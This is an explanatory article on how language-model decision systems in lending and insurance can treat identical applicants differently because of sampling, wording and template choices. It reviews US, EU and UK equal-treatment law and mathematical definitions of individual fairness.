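# Consistent treatment of similar people by language model decision systems

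## How a language model reaches a decision about a person

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, and a model can answer questions about a document using the same mechanism it uses to continue a sentence. Banks and insurers hold many documents about people, such as loan applications, medical reports, claims and complaints. A language model can summarise one of these documents, extract its figures, recommend a decision or, if the firm allows it, make the decision.

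Lenders and insurers have legal duties, which vary by country and product, to treat like cases alike. A conventional scoring formula helps meet these duties because two people with the same numbers get the same score. A language model doesn't guarantee this consistency, because its output depends on the exact text it is given, and two people in the same circumstances rarely write the same text. Even the same text can produce different outputs if the model is run twice.

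Ana and Ben are imaginary loan applicants who each ask for $12,000 over 36 months to pay off credit cards. Each takes home $3,900 a month, pays $1,300 in rent, has held the same job for four years and missed one card payment in March 2025. The application form has a box for explaining missed payments. Ana writes, "I was in hospital for three weeks in March 2025 and missed one card payment, which I paid in full the following month." Ben writes, "was in hospital 3 wks march 2025 so missed 1 card payment, paid it all the month after." The two applications contain the same facts and differ only in wording.

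### From application to outcome

Ana's file consists of the facts and text about her that the lender will use to decide. Her explanation is already prose, but her income and rent are stored in a database, so someone at the lender has to choose a text format for them that the language model can read. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) compares six such formats on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. One is a list of names and values between braces, another is a string of short clauses ("income is 3,900, rent is 1,300"), and a third is an ordinary sentence about the applicant.

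The lender's software then adds the file to a prompt template, the fixed instructions that accompany every application. Templates can be very short. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) told their models to act as a loan officer, gave them one applicant's race and credit score, and asked whether to approve the loan or what interest rate to charge. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), a study of complaints against US financial firms, uses a much longer template. It defines three outcomes (no action, a non-monetary correction, a payment), lists questions to consider, and leaves a slot for the complainant's own words. It also states that about 66% of complaints need no action and only 3% lead to a payment, so the template settles much of the decision before any complaint is added.

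Next the model processes the combined text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Suppose the template asks for one word, "approve" or "decline", and each word is a single token. For Ana the model might give "approve" a probability of 0.62 and "decline" 0.38. Other tokens also get some probability, since the model could begin a reply such as "It depends", so developers often restrict the output. Cook and Kazinnik used a formal grammar that allowed only yes or no for approvals and only numbers for interest rates.

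A rule then turns these probabilities into an outcome, which a member of staff may confirm or overturn. The decision system consists of the text, the template, the model, the rule and the human review. A change to any of these can change Ana's result.

### Labels, probabilities and temperature

A label is a single answer, such as "approve", and its probability measures how strongly the model favours it over the alternatives. The lender's software can pick different labels from the same probabilities, depending on how it chooses.

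One method is sampling, in which the software draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest token. The model first computes a raw score z for each candidate token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidates. At T = 1, Ana's 0.62 stays at 0.62, and the system declines her in about 38 runs out of 100. At T = 0.5 her chance of approval rises to about 0.73. At T = 2 it falls to about 0.56, close to a coin toss. The formula breaks down at T = 0, so by convention "temperature zero" means that the software always takes the likeliest token. Ana then gets "approve" every time, provided that the underlying probabilities stay put.

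A language model does not always make the same decision when given the same text twice. Priest ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at temperature zero and later submitted identical texts again. About 97.2% of the decisions matched. Cook and Kazinnik avoided the problem by running open models on their own hardware in a deterministic mode, in which the same input always gives the same output. A lender that rents a model over the internet may not have that option.

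The lender can also skip the label and apply a cutoff to the probability. Suppose Ana's probability of "approve" is 0.62 and Ben's less polished paragraph lowers his to 0.55. These probabilities stay the same whichever rule the lender uses, but the outcomes can differ. If the software picks the most likely word, both applicants get a loan. If the lender approves only above 0.60, Ana gets one and Ben does not. If the software samples at T = 1, Ana has a 62% chance of approval and Ben has a 55% chance.

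A label can thus stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. Priest also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted outcome instead of generated text. He submitted 36 rewrites of each complaint, in the styles of writers of different ages, places, education and social status. In one set of rewrites, Jev's most likely outcome was the same across all 36 versions for 63% of complaints. But in roughly a quarter of those cases, the probability of a payment varied by more than 0.10 between versions. If payment had depended on a cutoff within that range, some complainants would have got different answers depending on how their complaint was written.

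When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many recent models do, a high probability for the final label does not show that another run would produce the same label. Each word of the reasoning becomes input for the next. One run on Ben's file might begin with the missed payment and another with his four years in the same job. By the time the model reaches the label, the probability of "decline" may be close to 1 in the first run, and that of "approve" close to 1 in the second.

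Human review comes last, and its value depends on how the lender organises it. At an August 2026 meeting of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best asked whether reviewers have enough information, time and authority to question a result instead of accepting it (NAIC, 2026). A loan officer who sees only the word "decline" and a tidy paragraph of reasons has little basis for questioning the decision, and cannot tell whether a second run would have produced equally tidy reasons for approval.

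### What lenders and insurers use language models for

In most of the documented uses in 2025 and 2026, the language model does not make the decision. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledged in June 2025 that handing lending decisions directly to a language model "is not standard practice", and they presented their experiment as a worst case.

Credit scoring still relies largely on other kinds of model. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks already using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For scoring, the banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of splits on recorded data such as income or past arrears. Ben's spelling is not an input to such a model. The sample is small, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it. Cambridge Judge Business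 School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts the use of AI for credit risk modelling at 54%, but that figure covers all kinds of AI, so it does not show that language models are scoring borrowers.

Generative AI, which produces text or images and includes language models, is used in banks mainly for IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support, according to a speech by Pedro Machado, a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board (*Technology is neutral, governance is not*, 2026). He also said that more than 85% of large supervised banks use some form of AI. Some uses are closer to the lending decision. At TD Bank, a system gathers missing documents and verifies the data in mortgage applications (Crosman, *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, 2026). PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide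 Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that go further in business lending and let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

Insurers show a similar pattern. The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the reported uses, 64% were internal tools, such as those that extract data from medical reports or assist underwriters, the staff who assess risks and set terms. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) counts only 84 of the survey's 957 uses as agentic, meaning that the system carries out a series of steps with some independence. EIOPA noted elsewhere that before insurers began adopting generative AI, most of their AI was conventional machine learning trained on labelled data.

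Imsirovic's account of the US market is consistent with this. Insurers typically tell him that they do not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. They mostly use it to turn unstructured documents into structured data for underwriting and to write summaries for claims adjusters, as the NAIC minutes record. His evidence comes from conversations, because AM Best has no formal process for collecting such data, and insurers have reasons to describe their controls favourably to a rating agency. In *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human* (Davis, 2026), a vice-president at the insurer Hiscox similarly says that AI shows underwriters more data about a risk but that they still make the decision.

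There is less public evidence on how firms use language models to handle complaints. Priest writes that firms increasingly use them to triage and resolve complaints, but his own evidence comes from an experiment on published complaints, not from a firm's live system.

Variation in a language model's output can affect a decision even when staff make it. Suppose an underwriter works from a model's summary of Ben's file, and the summary mentions the hospital stay on one run but omits it on another. The underwriter could reasonably reach a different conclusion from each version. The same problem can arise with a conventional scoring model if a language model extracts the figures it uses. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the surveys count uses and do not measure how stable the summaries are.

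### Average gaps and individual treatment

Research on fairness in automated decisions has mostly compared groups. A group disparity is a difference in average outcomes, such as when a lender approves 70% of men and 64% of women. Researchers define the absence of disparity in several ways, and Azime and colleagues used two of them. Statistical parity means equal approval rates across groups, and equality of opportunity means equal approval rates across groups among the applicants who deserve approval.

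Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment, whatever the group averages are. Ana and Ben are as similar as two loan applicants can be, so a system that approves one and declines the other violates this requirement, even if it approves 70% of people who write like Ana and 70% of people who write like Ben.

The average gap between writing styles can be small even when style changes individual decisions. When GPT-4o-mini decided 1,000 held-out complaints, each in 36 styles, the largest average gap between styles was 0.47 percentage points in the rate of monetary remedies. Yet Priest reports that two style versions of the same complaint received different monetary decisions 3.8% of the time, which is not trivial given that only 8.6% of all versions received money. If a formal style helps one complainant and hurts another, the two effects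 cancel in the average, but each still counts as a disagreement. Some rewrites accidentally altered a fact, but the disagreement persisted among rewrites that passed a separate check of the facts.

### Three sources of variation

A system's output can differ when it processes exactly the same text again (run-to-run variation) or when the same facts come in different words, order or layout (wording variation). Changing the prompt template keeps the applicant's words but alters the text around them, including the format of the numbers, the order of the permitted answers and any worked examples.

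Priest's tests of Jev suggest their relative size in one system. He measured how much probability moved between outcomes when one thing changed. Scoring the same complaint twice produced an average shift of 0.021, or about two percentage points. Reversing the order of the three permitted outcomes, a small template change, produced a shift of 0.058. Comparing two rewrites of the complaint in the same style, produced by different models, showed a shift of 0.091. The two larger figures include some run-to-run noise, and the order of the three could differ in another model.

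Run-to-run variation works like a lottery. If Ana and Ben had submitted identical text, both would have had the same chance of approval, so the system would not have favoured either of them in advance. This variation matters most to applicants near the borderline, since someone with a 0.99 probability of approval will be approved in almost every run.

People's vocabulary, grammar and politeness vary with age, education and social status, so a system that responds to wording can disadvantage a group even when it isn't given a protected trait such as race or sex. Models differ in how much wording affects them. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) separated the effect of the applicant's profile on simulated loan decisions from the effect of phrasing. For two of Google's Gemma models, the profile accounted for most of the variation that the analysis could explain. Meta's 70-billion-parameter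 Llama model responded strongly to the profile but also noticeably to the phrasing. Wording may matter more when the model rates risk on a five-point scale, where neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart.

Once a template is fixed, Ana and Ben get the same instructions, so the template alone cannot explain why one of them succeeds and the other fails. The choice of template can still change who gets a loan. Azime and colleagues found that the format of the loan data changed both accuracy and the gap between men and women, and that some formats that raised accuracy also widened the gap. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved accuracy but had mixed effects on fairness. The ten open models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and in the default format none of them beat a simple statistical formula, so the exact effect sizes are weak evidence about current systems.

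If the lender edits the template between Ana's application and Ben's, the two are assessed differently. An update to the model has the same effect, and Imsirovic pointed out to the NAIC meeting that a vendor's change can alter a system's behaviour even when the insurer changes nothing. A lender can record the date of a template edit and test the new version on old files, but it has no comparable control over how applicants write. Ben could apply again tomorrow and get a better result from the model's random sampling, but he would probably describe his hospital stay in much the same way.

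## What insurance and lending law require

Whether Ben has a legal complaint about his result depends partly on what he applied for. US insurance law generally forbids insurers to charge different prices to people who present the same risk, unless a difference in cost justifies it. US lending law has no such general rule. It prohibits lenders from basing decisions on certain traits, such as race and sex, but otherwise leaves them largely free to treat similar applicants inconsistently.

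### Insurance: people in the same risk class

US insurance law is mostly state law, but the states share much of their wording because they copy model laws that the NAIC drafts. A model law has no force until a state legislature adopts it, often with changes. For life insurance, section 4(G) of the NAIC's *Unfair Trade Practices Act* (2021) forbids unfair discrimination between people of the "same class and equal expectation of life" in rates, dividends, benefits or other terms. A class is a group of customers whom the insurer expects to have similar claims, such as non-smoking men aged 40. The section's clause on accident and health insurance has the same structure, but applies to people who present "essentially the same hazard", or roughly the same risk of a claim.

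Neither the life clause nor the health clause mentions a protected trait, so a customer who relies on either needs to show only that someone in the same class got better treatment without a good reason. A separate clause forbids insurers from refusing or limiting cover because of a person's sex, marital status, race, religion or national origin.

Whether an insurer has a good reason to treat people differently depends mainly on cost. Shapo (2020), in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law*, cites an NAIC handbook's example in which charging a man and a woman different prices is discrimination, but is unfair only if expected costs cannot reasonably explain the difference. The law firm Foley & Lardner suggests a similar working definition in *What Is a Policy Under Unfair Trade Practices Laws* (2021), under which worse terms are unfair when they do not result from sound actuarial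 principles, the statistical methods insurers use to estimate future claims.

State rating laws set the main rules on price for car, home and other property and casualty insurance. They require that rates not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". Shapo traces the last phrase to 1945, when Congress left insurance regulation to the states on condition that they did regulate it, and the states responded with laws that tied price to cost. Nevada's version treats a rate as unfairly discriminatory if it "clearly fails to reflect equitably the difference in expected losses and expenses". A rating factor only has to predict losses, not cause them. A Florida appeals court rejected a causation test in 1983, when the state's insurance commissioner tried to ban the use of sex, marital status and school results.

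Shapo is a lawyer and former regulator who opposes wider tests of discrimination, but regulators with different concerns have read the rating laws similarly. In the early 2010s some insurers began to adjust premiums according to how large an increase each customer would tolerate, a practice called price optimization. Maryland issued a bulletin against it in October 2014, and more than a dozen other jurisdictions had issued bulletins or policies on it by late 2015. The NAIC then recommended in a white paper (2015) that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage, apart from temporary differences while an insurer phases in new rates. It listed several factors that insurers should not use to set prices, including a customer's "propensity to ask questions or file complaints".

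A Texas case tested whether the duty extends to agents' commissions. The insurer Progressive let its independent agents choose a commission of 15%, 10% or 7% on a new policy, and added the commission to the customer's premium. Progressive received the same amount whichever rate the agent chose. Antonio Cortez, who had paid the 10% commission, sued on the ground that customers with the same risk could pay less. The court first ruled for Progressive, holding that unfair discrimination had to involve a listed trait such as race or disability. The Texas Department of Insurance objected in *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0057-00* (2000), noting that Texas had banned unequal treatment within a risk class since at least 1909, long before it banned discrimination based on those traits.

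On rehearing *Cortez v. Progressive County Mutual Insurance Company* in 2001, the Texas Court of Appeals reversed itself and held that the statute protects "similarly situated insureds" whether or not they belong to a particular group. The court did not decide whether Progressive had broken the law, and sent the case back because nobody had yet established that a customer who paid less was in the same class as Cortez.

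### Ana and Ben as insurance customers

Suppose Ana and Ben apply for disability insurance, which replaces part of a person's income during a long illness. They have the same age, job and medical history, and both mention three weeks in hospital in their application letters. The insurer's manual puts them in the same class, but a language model then reads the letters and prices Ana's policy at $60 a month and Ben's at $78.

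If the difference is purely random, the extra $18 is unrelated to Ben's expected claims, and the insurer cannot justify it with actuarial evidence. This looks like a breach of the health clause as worded. *Cortez* supports that view, since nothing about Cortez's own risk explained why he paid more. This is an inference, however, and a court might treat accidental variation differently, because Progressive's agents chose their commissions deliberately.

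The insurer could argue that Ana and Ben had the same chance of the lower price, but that defence is weak if the court looks at what each person paid, as the Texas court did. The insurer might also point out that human underwriters disagree with one another. Regulators do accept some judgement in pricing, and the NAIC's white paper acknowledges that cost estimates are imprecise. But the white paper was discussing judgement in choosing rates for whole groups of customers, not in charging two members of one group different amounts.

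Under the NAIC model act, unfair discrimination is an unfair trade practice only if the insurer commits it flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the law, or often enough to indicate a general business practice. One stray result would probably not qualify, but a system that handles many applications could reach the frequency threshold more easily. At the 2.8% mismatch rate in Priest's repeat test, about 1,400 of 50,000 applicants would get a different result on a second run. An insurer that had measured this rate and kept using the system would also find it harder to deny conscious disregard.

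Ben's position is less clear if the insurer declines him instead of charging more. The model act's life clause covers rates, benefits and terms but does not expressly mention refusals to insure, and its property and casualty clauses cover refusals only for particular reasons, such as a building's location. Some states go further. Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 746.015* applies the same-class rule to "the availability of insurance" as well as its price. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Order of the Commissioner of Insurance* (1979) adopted a rule on applicants for life and disability insurance who have physical or mental impairments. According to the order, insurers may not classify people arbitrarily, "without a rational basis for each decision". A random refusal after a hospital stay would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

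If the price difference comes from wording, the insurer could also try to defend it by showing that people who write like Ben make more claims. Because a rating factor needs only to predict losses, good evidence of this might justify the higher price. Without such evidence, Ben has a stronger case than he would if the difference were random, because he can resubmit the same letter and show that he keeps getting the higher price.

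Ben's style may also be more common in one ethnic group. He can rely on the same-class rule without proving this, but the link to ethnicity becomes important if the style does predict claims. Shapo wrote in 2020 that no controlling state insurance law treated a neutral factor's disproportionate effect on a protected group as unfair discrimination. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that takes such effects into account for some insurance algorithms and outside data. The National Council of Insurance Legislators has also moved towards wider protection by naming "proxy discrimination" in the purposes of its model rating law (NCOIL, 2026).

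An insurer faces a similar problem if it edits the template between Ana's claim and Ben's, then pays one and refuses the other. Soon after *Cortez*, a lawyer for insurers reported in Insurance Journal's *Court of Appeals Expands Scope of Discrimination Statute* (2001) that some policyholders' lawyers were already making this kind of argument about changes in how insurers handled mold claims. She thought the argument went far beyond what the legislature intended. Texas allowed customers to sue under its statute, with penalties of up to $25,000 per claimant for a knowing violation. The NAIC model act creates no private right to sue, so in states that follow it closely Ben would depend on the regulator to act.

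### Lending: forbidden reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US statute on discrimination in lending. Congress passed it in 1974 to cover sex and marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, color, religion, national origin and age. It also protects people who receive public assistance income or who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. A lender may not discriminate on any of these grounds in "any aspect of a credit transaction". The Act does not otherwise require a lender to give similar applicants the same answer.

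Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, for example by asking older applicants for extra documents. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disproportionately hurts a protected group. Under the traditional test for lending, a lender could defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need, but would still lose if another practice could meet that need equally well with less unequal effects.

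Lenders rarely admit to disparate treatment, so bank examiners look for it by comparing files. Under procedures that US regulators issued jointly in 2009, examiners choose a protected group and a comparison group, and concentrate on borderline applicants. For a well-qualified applicant in the protected group who was declined, they look for approved applicants in the comparison group who were no better qualified. Such a pair is evidence but not proof, and the lender has a chance to explain it. Examiners also check whether staff gave one group more help, such as inviting its members to explain a missed payment.

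If Ben belongs to the protected group and Ana does not, an examiner would want to discuss their loan files. The lender might rerun both files many times and show that the two applicants are approved equally often. This would suggest that the trait played no part, and a purely random difference unrelated to a protected trait does not appear to breach ECOA. The same evidence that helps a lender defend itself would bring an insurer close to admitting a violation. It would not help a lender whose staff reran some applicants' files until they were approved but not others', because that difference in help could itself be disparate treatment.

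ECOA puts some indirect pressure on lenders to be consistent by making them give reasons for denials. A rejected applicant has a right to a statement of the specific main reasons, and under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a vague reference to internal standards or a failed score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A letter telling Ben that the lender declined him because he missed a card payment would cite a real fact, but Ana missed a payment too, and the lender approved her. If the outcomes differed because of a random draw or an informal sentence, the letter omits that cause. Whether the omission makes the notice legally inaccurate is an open question, since the missed payment may still have lowered Ben's chances. If the lender gets its reasons by asking the model to explain its answer, those reasons may not match what produced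 the decision.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, removed that test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and effective July 21. The change followed a 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

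The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which forbids a creditor to discriminate "on the basis of" a trait and, in the agency's reading, does not refer to the consequences of actions. The Fair Housing Act refers to consequences as well as the mindset of the person acting, which is partly why the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. The CFPB says that the 1977 regulation relied only on congressional committee reports, and that these cannot make up for words missing from ECOA. It also argues that fear of liability could lead lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies, which ECOA is meant to prevent, and could discourage new ways of lending.

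Critics read the same history as support for the effects test. A 1976 Senate report on ECOA stated that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress chose the words "on the basis of" with *Griggs* in mind, and then amended the Act several times without rejecting the effects test. Many commenters told the CFPB that the test is especially important for AI decisions, where a harmful pattern can arise without anyone intending it.

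The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations challenged the rule in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders are subject to the new version. Written arguments are scheduled to run until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. The case could also end without a ruling on disparate impact, because the plaintiffs must first show that the rule directly interferes with their core business activities, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes is often difficult for organisations.

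Even if the rule survives, courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask the court to reject the agency's reading. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the current Supreme Court may well side with the agency.

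Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and other credit for buying or improving a home. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but that would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing these claims under the Act. State law can be broader, and NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes. Ana and Ben want to pay off credit cards and are not offering a home as security, so the Fair Housing Act would not help them and state law would matter most.

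### When writing style tracks a protected trait

Suppose Ben learned English as an adult, and the lender's model approves fewer people who write as he does, regardless of their finances. Before July 2026, he could have relied on Regulation B's effects test. The lender would have had to explain why writing style needed to affect the decision, and Ben could have answered that the lender could extract the facts from an application and ignore the prose. Under the new regulation, he has to show disparate treatment.

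That is difficult if the lender never knew about the pattern. The CFPB's revised commentary still forbids neutral criteria that stand in for a protected trait, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or hurt people because of that trait. A lender that told its model to favour "native-sounding" applications would be at serious risk of breaking this rule. The outcome is less certain for a lender that discovered the pattern in testing and kept using the model. In a 1979 constitutional case, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. If courts apply that rule to lending, knowledge alone may not establish intent, though it could still be evidence of it.

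A model might also infer national origin from Ben's grammar and give it weight without being instructed to. Ben could argue that the lender decided "on the basis of" national origin because its own system used the trait. The lender could reply that no person intended this. ECOA's text does not settle the question, and the CFPB's emphasis on intention favours the lender.

### Equal treatment in the EU and the UK

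European equality law is closer to US lending law than to the US insurance rule because it usually requires a protected trait, but it gives more protection against neutral practices. The UK's Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination. A practice is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The claimant does not have to prove intent. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a staff promotion test, the UK Supreme Court held that claimants also do not have to explain why the practice disadvantages their group. This would help Ben if he could show a pattern in a model's decisions but not what caused it.

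EU directives contain similar rules on race and sex in access to services. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the sex discrimination rules in 2011, insurers had to stop charging men and women different premiums for new policies from December 2012, even where sex predicted claims. The EU's consumer credit directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, also bars discrimination in access to credit on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These grounds include language, but it is uncertain whether that covers a person's writing style.

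A random difference between Ana and Ben would probably not breach these rules unless it put a protected group at a disadvantage. Some narrower rules limit how differently firms can treat similar customers, even when no protected trait is involved. Since January 2022, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has barred home and motor insurers from quoting an existing customer a higher renewal price than they would offer an equivalent new customer. An insurer that used a model to price both from free text could break that rule by accident.

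## Individual fairness when the decision maker is random

A court hearing an insurance dispute like *Cortez* looks at what each customer paid, whereas computer scientists usually define individual fairness by each person's chances of getting each outcome. The two approaches agree when a system always returns the same answer for the same file, but they can conflict when the answer depends on a random draw.

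The usual definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They worried that a firm could equalise its averages across groups and still treat individuals badly. The philosopher Will Fleisher retells one of their examples in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021). A college vets majority applicants carefully, then picks minority applicants at random until both groups have the same admission rate. A hard-working minority applicant therefore has no better chance than any other minority applicant.

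### Comparing two people's chances

Dwork and colleagues describe a decision system as a function M that gives each person a probability for every possible outcome. These probabilities are the person's outcome distribution. They also assume a similarity metric d, which measures how far apart two people are for the decision at hand. A distance of 0 means that they are alike in every way that matters, and a distance of 1 means that they are very different. The system is fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies

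D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between their outcome distributions. In words, two people's chances may differ by no more than the people themselves do. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, meaning a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

There are several ways to measure D. The simplest is total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability across all outcomes and halves the total:

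D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|

The halving avoids double counting, because any probability that one outcome loses must go to another.

Suppose the lender's system now gives Ana a 0.55 chance of approval and Ben a 0.45 chance. Their chances of approval differ by 0.10, and so do their chances of refusal. The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.10. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) points out that with only two outcomes, this distance equals the gap between the two approval chances. Ana and Ben have the same facts, so the distance between them as applicants is zero and any gap violates the condition.

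The full formula is useful when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose the lender can also refer an application to a loan officer. Ana's chances are 0.50 for approval, 0.40 for referral and 0.10 for refusal, while Ben's are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Someone who checked only approval rates would see no difference between them, but the total variation distance is 0.20. Priest used this measure to compare the probabilities that Jev gave to different rewrites of a complaint.

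The condition allows people who are not exactly alike to have slightly different chances. In Fleisher's example, two college applicants have similar grades and test scores, and the metric puts them 0.01 apart. An algorithm that has learned to respond to family wealth gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. This gap of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

Total variation distance works less well for rare outcomes and for prices. If Ana has a 1% chance of refusal and Ben has a 2% chance, the distance is only 0.01, although Ben is twice as likely to be refused. Dwork and colleagues also offer a measure based on ratios, which would put Ana and Ben about 0.69 apart (the natural logarithm of 2). For prices, total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If Ana's premium is certain to be $60, the distance is 1 whether Ben's is certain to be $61 or $600.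 A more natural rule limits the difference in price directly. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, write the condition as |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′). Here f could be the premium and L the number of dollars that one unit of distance can justify, so two customers at distance zero must pay the same.

### Equal chances and opposite answers

A lender that tossed a coin for every applicant would satisfy the condition, because all applicants would have the same outcome distribution and the distance between any two would be zero. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this, so they have the firm choose the system that minimises its expected losses, subject to the limit on how differently it treats similar people. A lender that tossed coins would lose a lot of money, which gives it a financial reason to use the facts in the file.

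Meeting the condition does not ensure that people are treated well. Fleisher imagines a college system that recommends rejecting every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, but a capable student could reasonably complain that the rejection was unfair. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at most necessary for fairness and cannot define it. Ben-David and colleagues use "unfair" more narrowly. In their framework, a decision about one person can be right or wrong, but it is unfair only in comparison with how someone else was treated. On that view, the college has made a serious mistake but has not been unfair to anyone. The disagreement matters in practice because a lender can satisfy the condition by lowering Ana's chance from 0.55 to Ben's 0.45, which leaves nobody better off.

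Individual fairness allows identical applicants to receive opposite answers when decisions are random. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 0.70 chance of approval and the software makes a separate draw for each of them. The probability that Ana succeeds and Ben fails is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the reverse is equally likely, so they get opposite answers 42% of the time even though their chances are equal. In general, two people with approval chances p and q get opposite answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

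| Ana's chance | Ben's chance | Total variation distance | Opposite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 50.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 5.9% |

The condition and the disagreement rate can thus rank systems in opposite orders. A system that gives Ana a 0.99 chance of a favourable answer and Ben a 0.95 chance violates the condition, but it rarely gives them different answers. If both chances are 0.50, the system satisfies the condition, yet Ana and Ben get different answers half the time. Changing the chances from 0.50 each to 0.55 for Ana and 0.45 for Ben barely changes the disagreement rate, even though Ben is now less likely than Ana to get a favourable answer.

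Randomness also makes unfair treatment harder for Ben to prove. Ben-David and colleagues argue that it should always be possible to show a violation of individual fairness with a small set of people. For the Dwork condition, two people are enough, such as a rejected student and a friend who got in with lower grades. This works if the rule is fixed or the probabilities are known. But if the decision involves a random draw, one approval and one refusal are consistent with equal chances, so Ben would need many repeated runs to show that his chance was lower.

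Equal chances may not satisfy someone who loses the draw. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, observe that a randomised system conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness because it can treat even the same person differently on different occasions. Randomisation also favours people who can apply repeatedly. An applicant with a 1% chance of approval who could apply 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

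Wu and colleagues analyse a simple way to give people with equal approval probabilities the same decision. The lender draws one random number between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose approval probability is at least that high. If Ana and Ben both have a probability of 0.70, they always get the same decision. If their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, they get different decisions only when the number falls between the two, which happens 10% of the time. With a shared draw, the disagreement rate equals the total variation distance between their decision distributions.

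Using one random number for all applicants makes the lender's total number of approvals unpredictable. If the lender drew a new number each morning and most applicants had an approval probability near 0.70, it would approve nearly everyone on about 70% of days and almost no one on the rest. Ana and Ben would also need to apply on the same day to get the same number. Giving each applicant a separate random number keeps the total steady, but Wu and colleagues prove that a standard way of doing this can be almost as unfair to similar pairs as tossing a coin for each person.

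### Why a cutoff breaks the condition

Lenders usually want a definite rule, such as approving everyone with a credit score of at least 650. Suppose the metric is the difference between two people's scores divided by 100, capped at 1. Applicants with scores of 649 and 651 are then only 0.02 apart. But the first is certain to be refused and the second is certain to be approved, so the distance between their outcomes is 1, the largest possible.

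Moving the cutoff doesn't help, because there will always be people just on either side of it. Ben-David and colleagues state the general result that if applicants' characteristics vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition give everyone the same answer. This is because if you change a refused applicant's file in tiny steps until it matches an approved applicant's, the answer has to flip somewhere along the way, and at that point two almost identical people get opposite results. Real credit scores are whole numbers, so they don't vary continuously, but the condition still fails unless the metric treats people one point apart as completely different.

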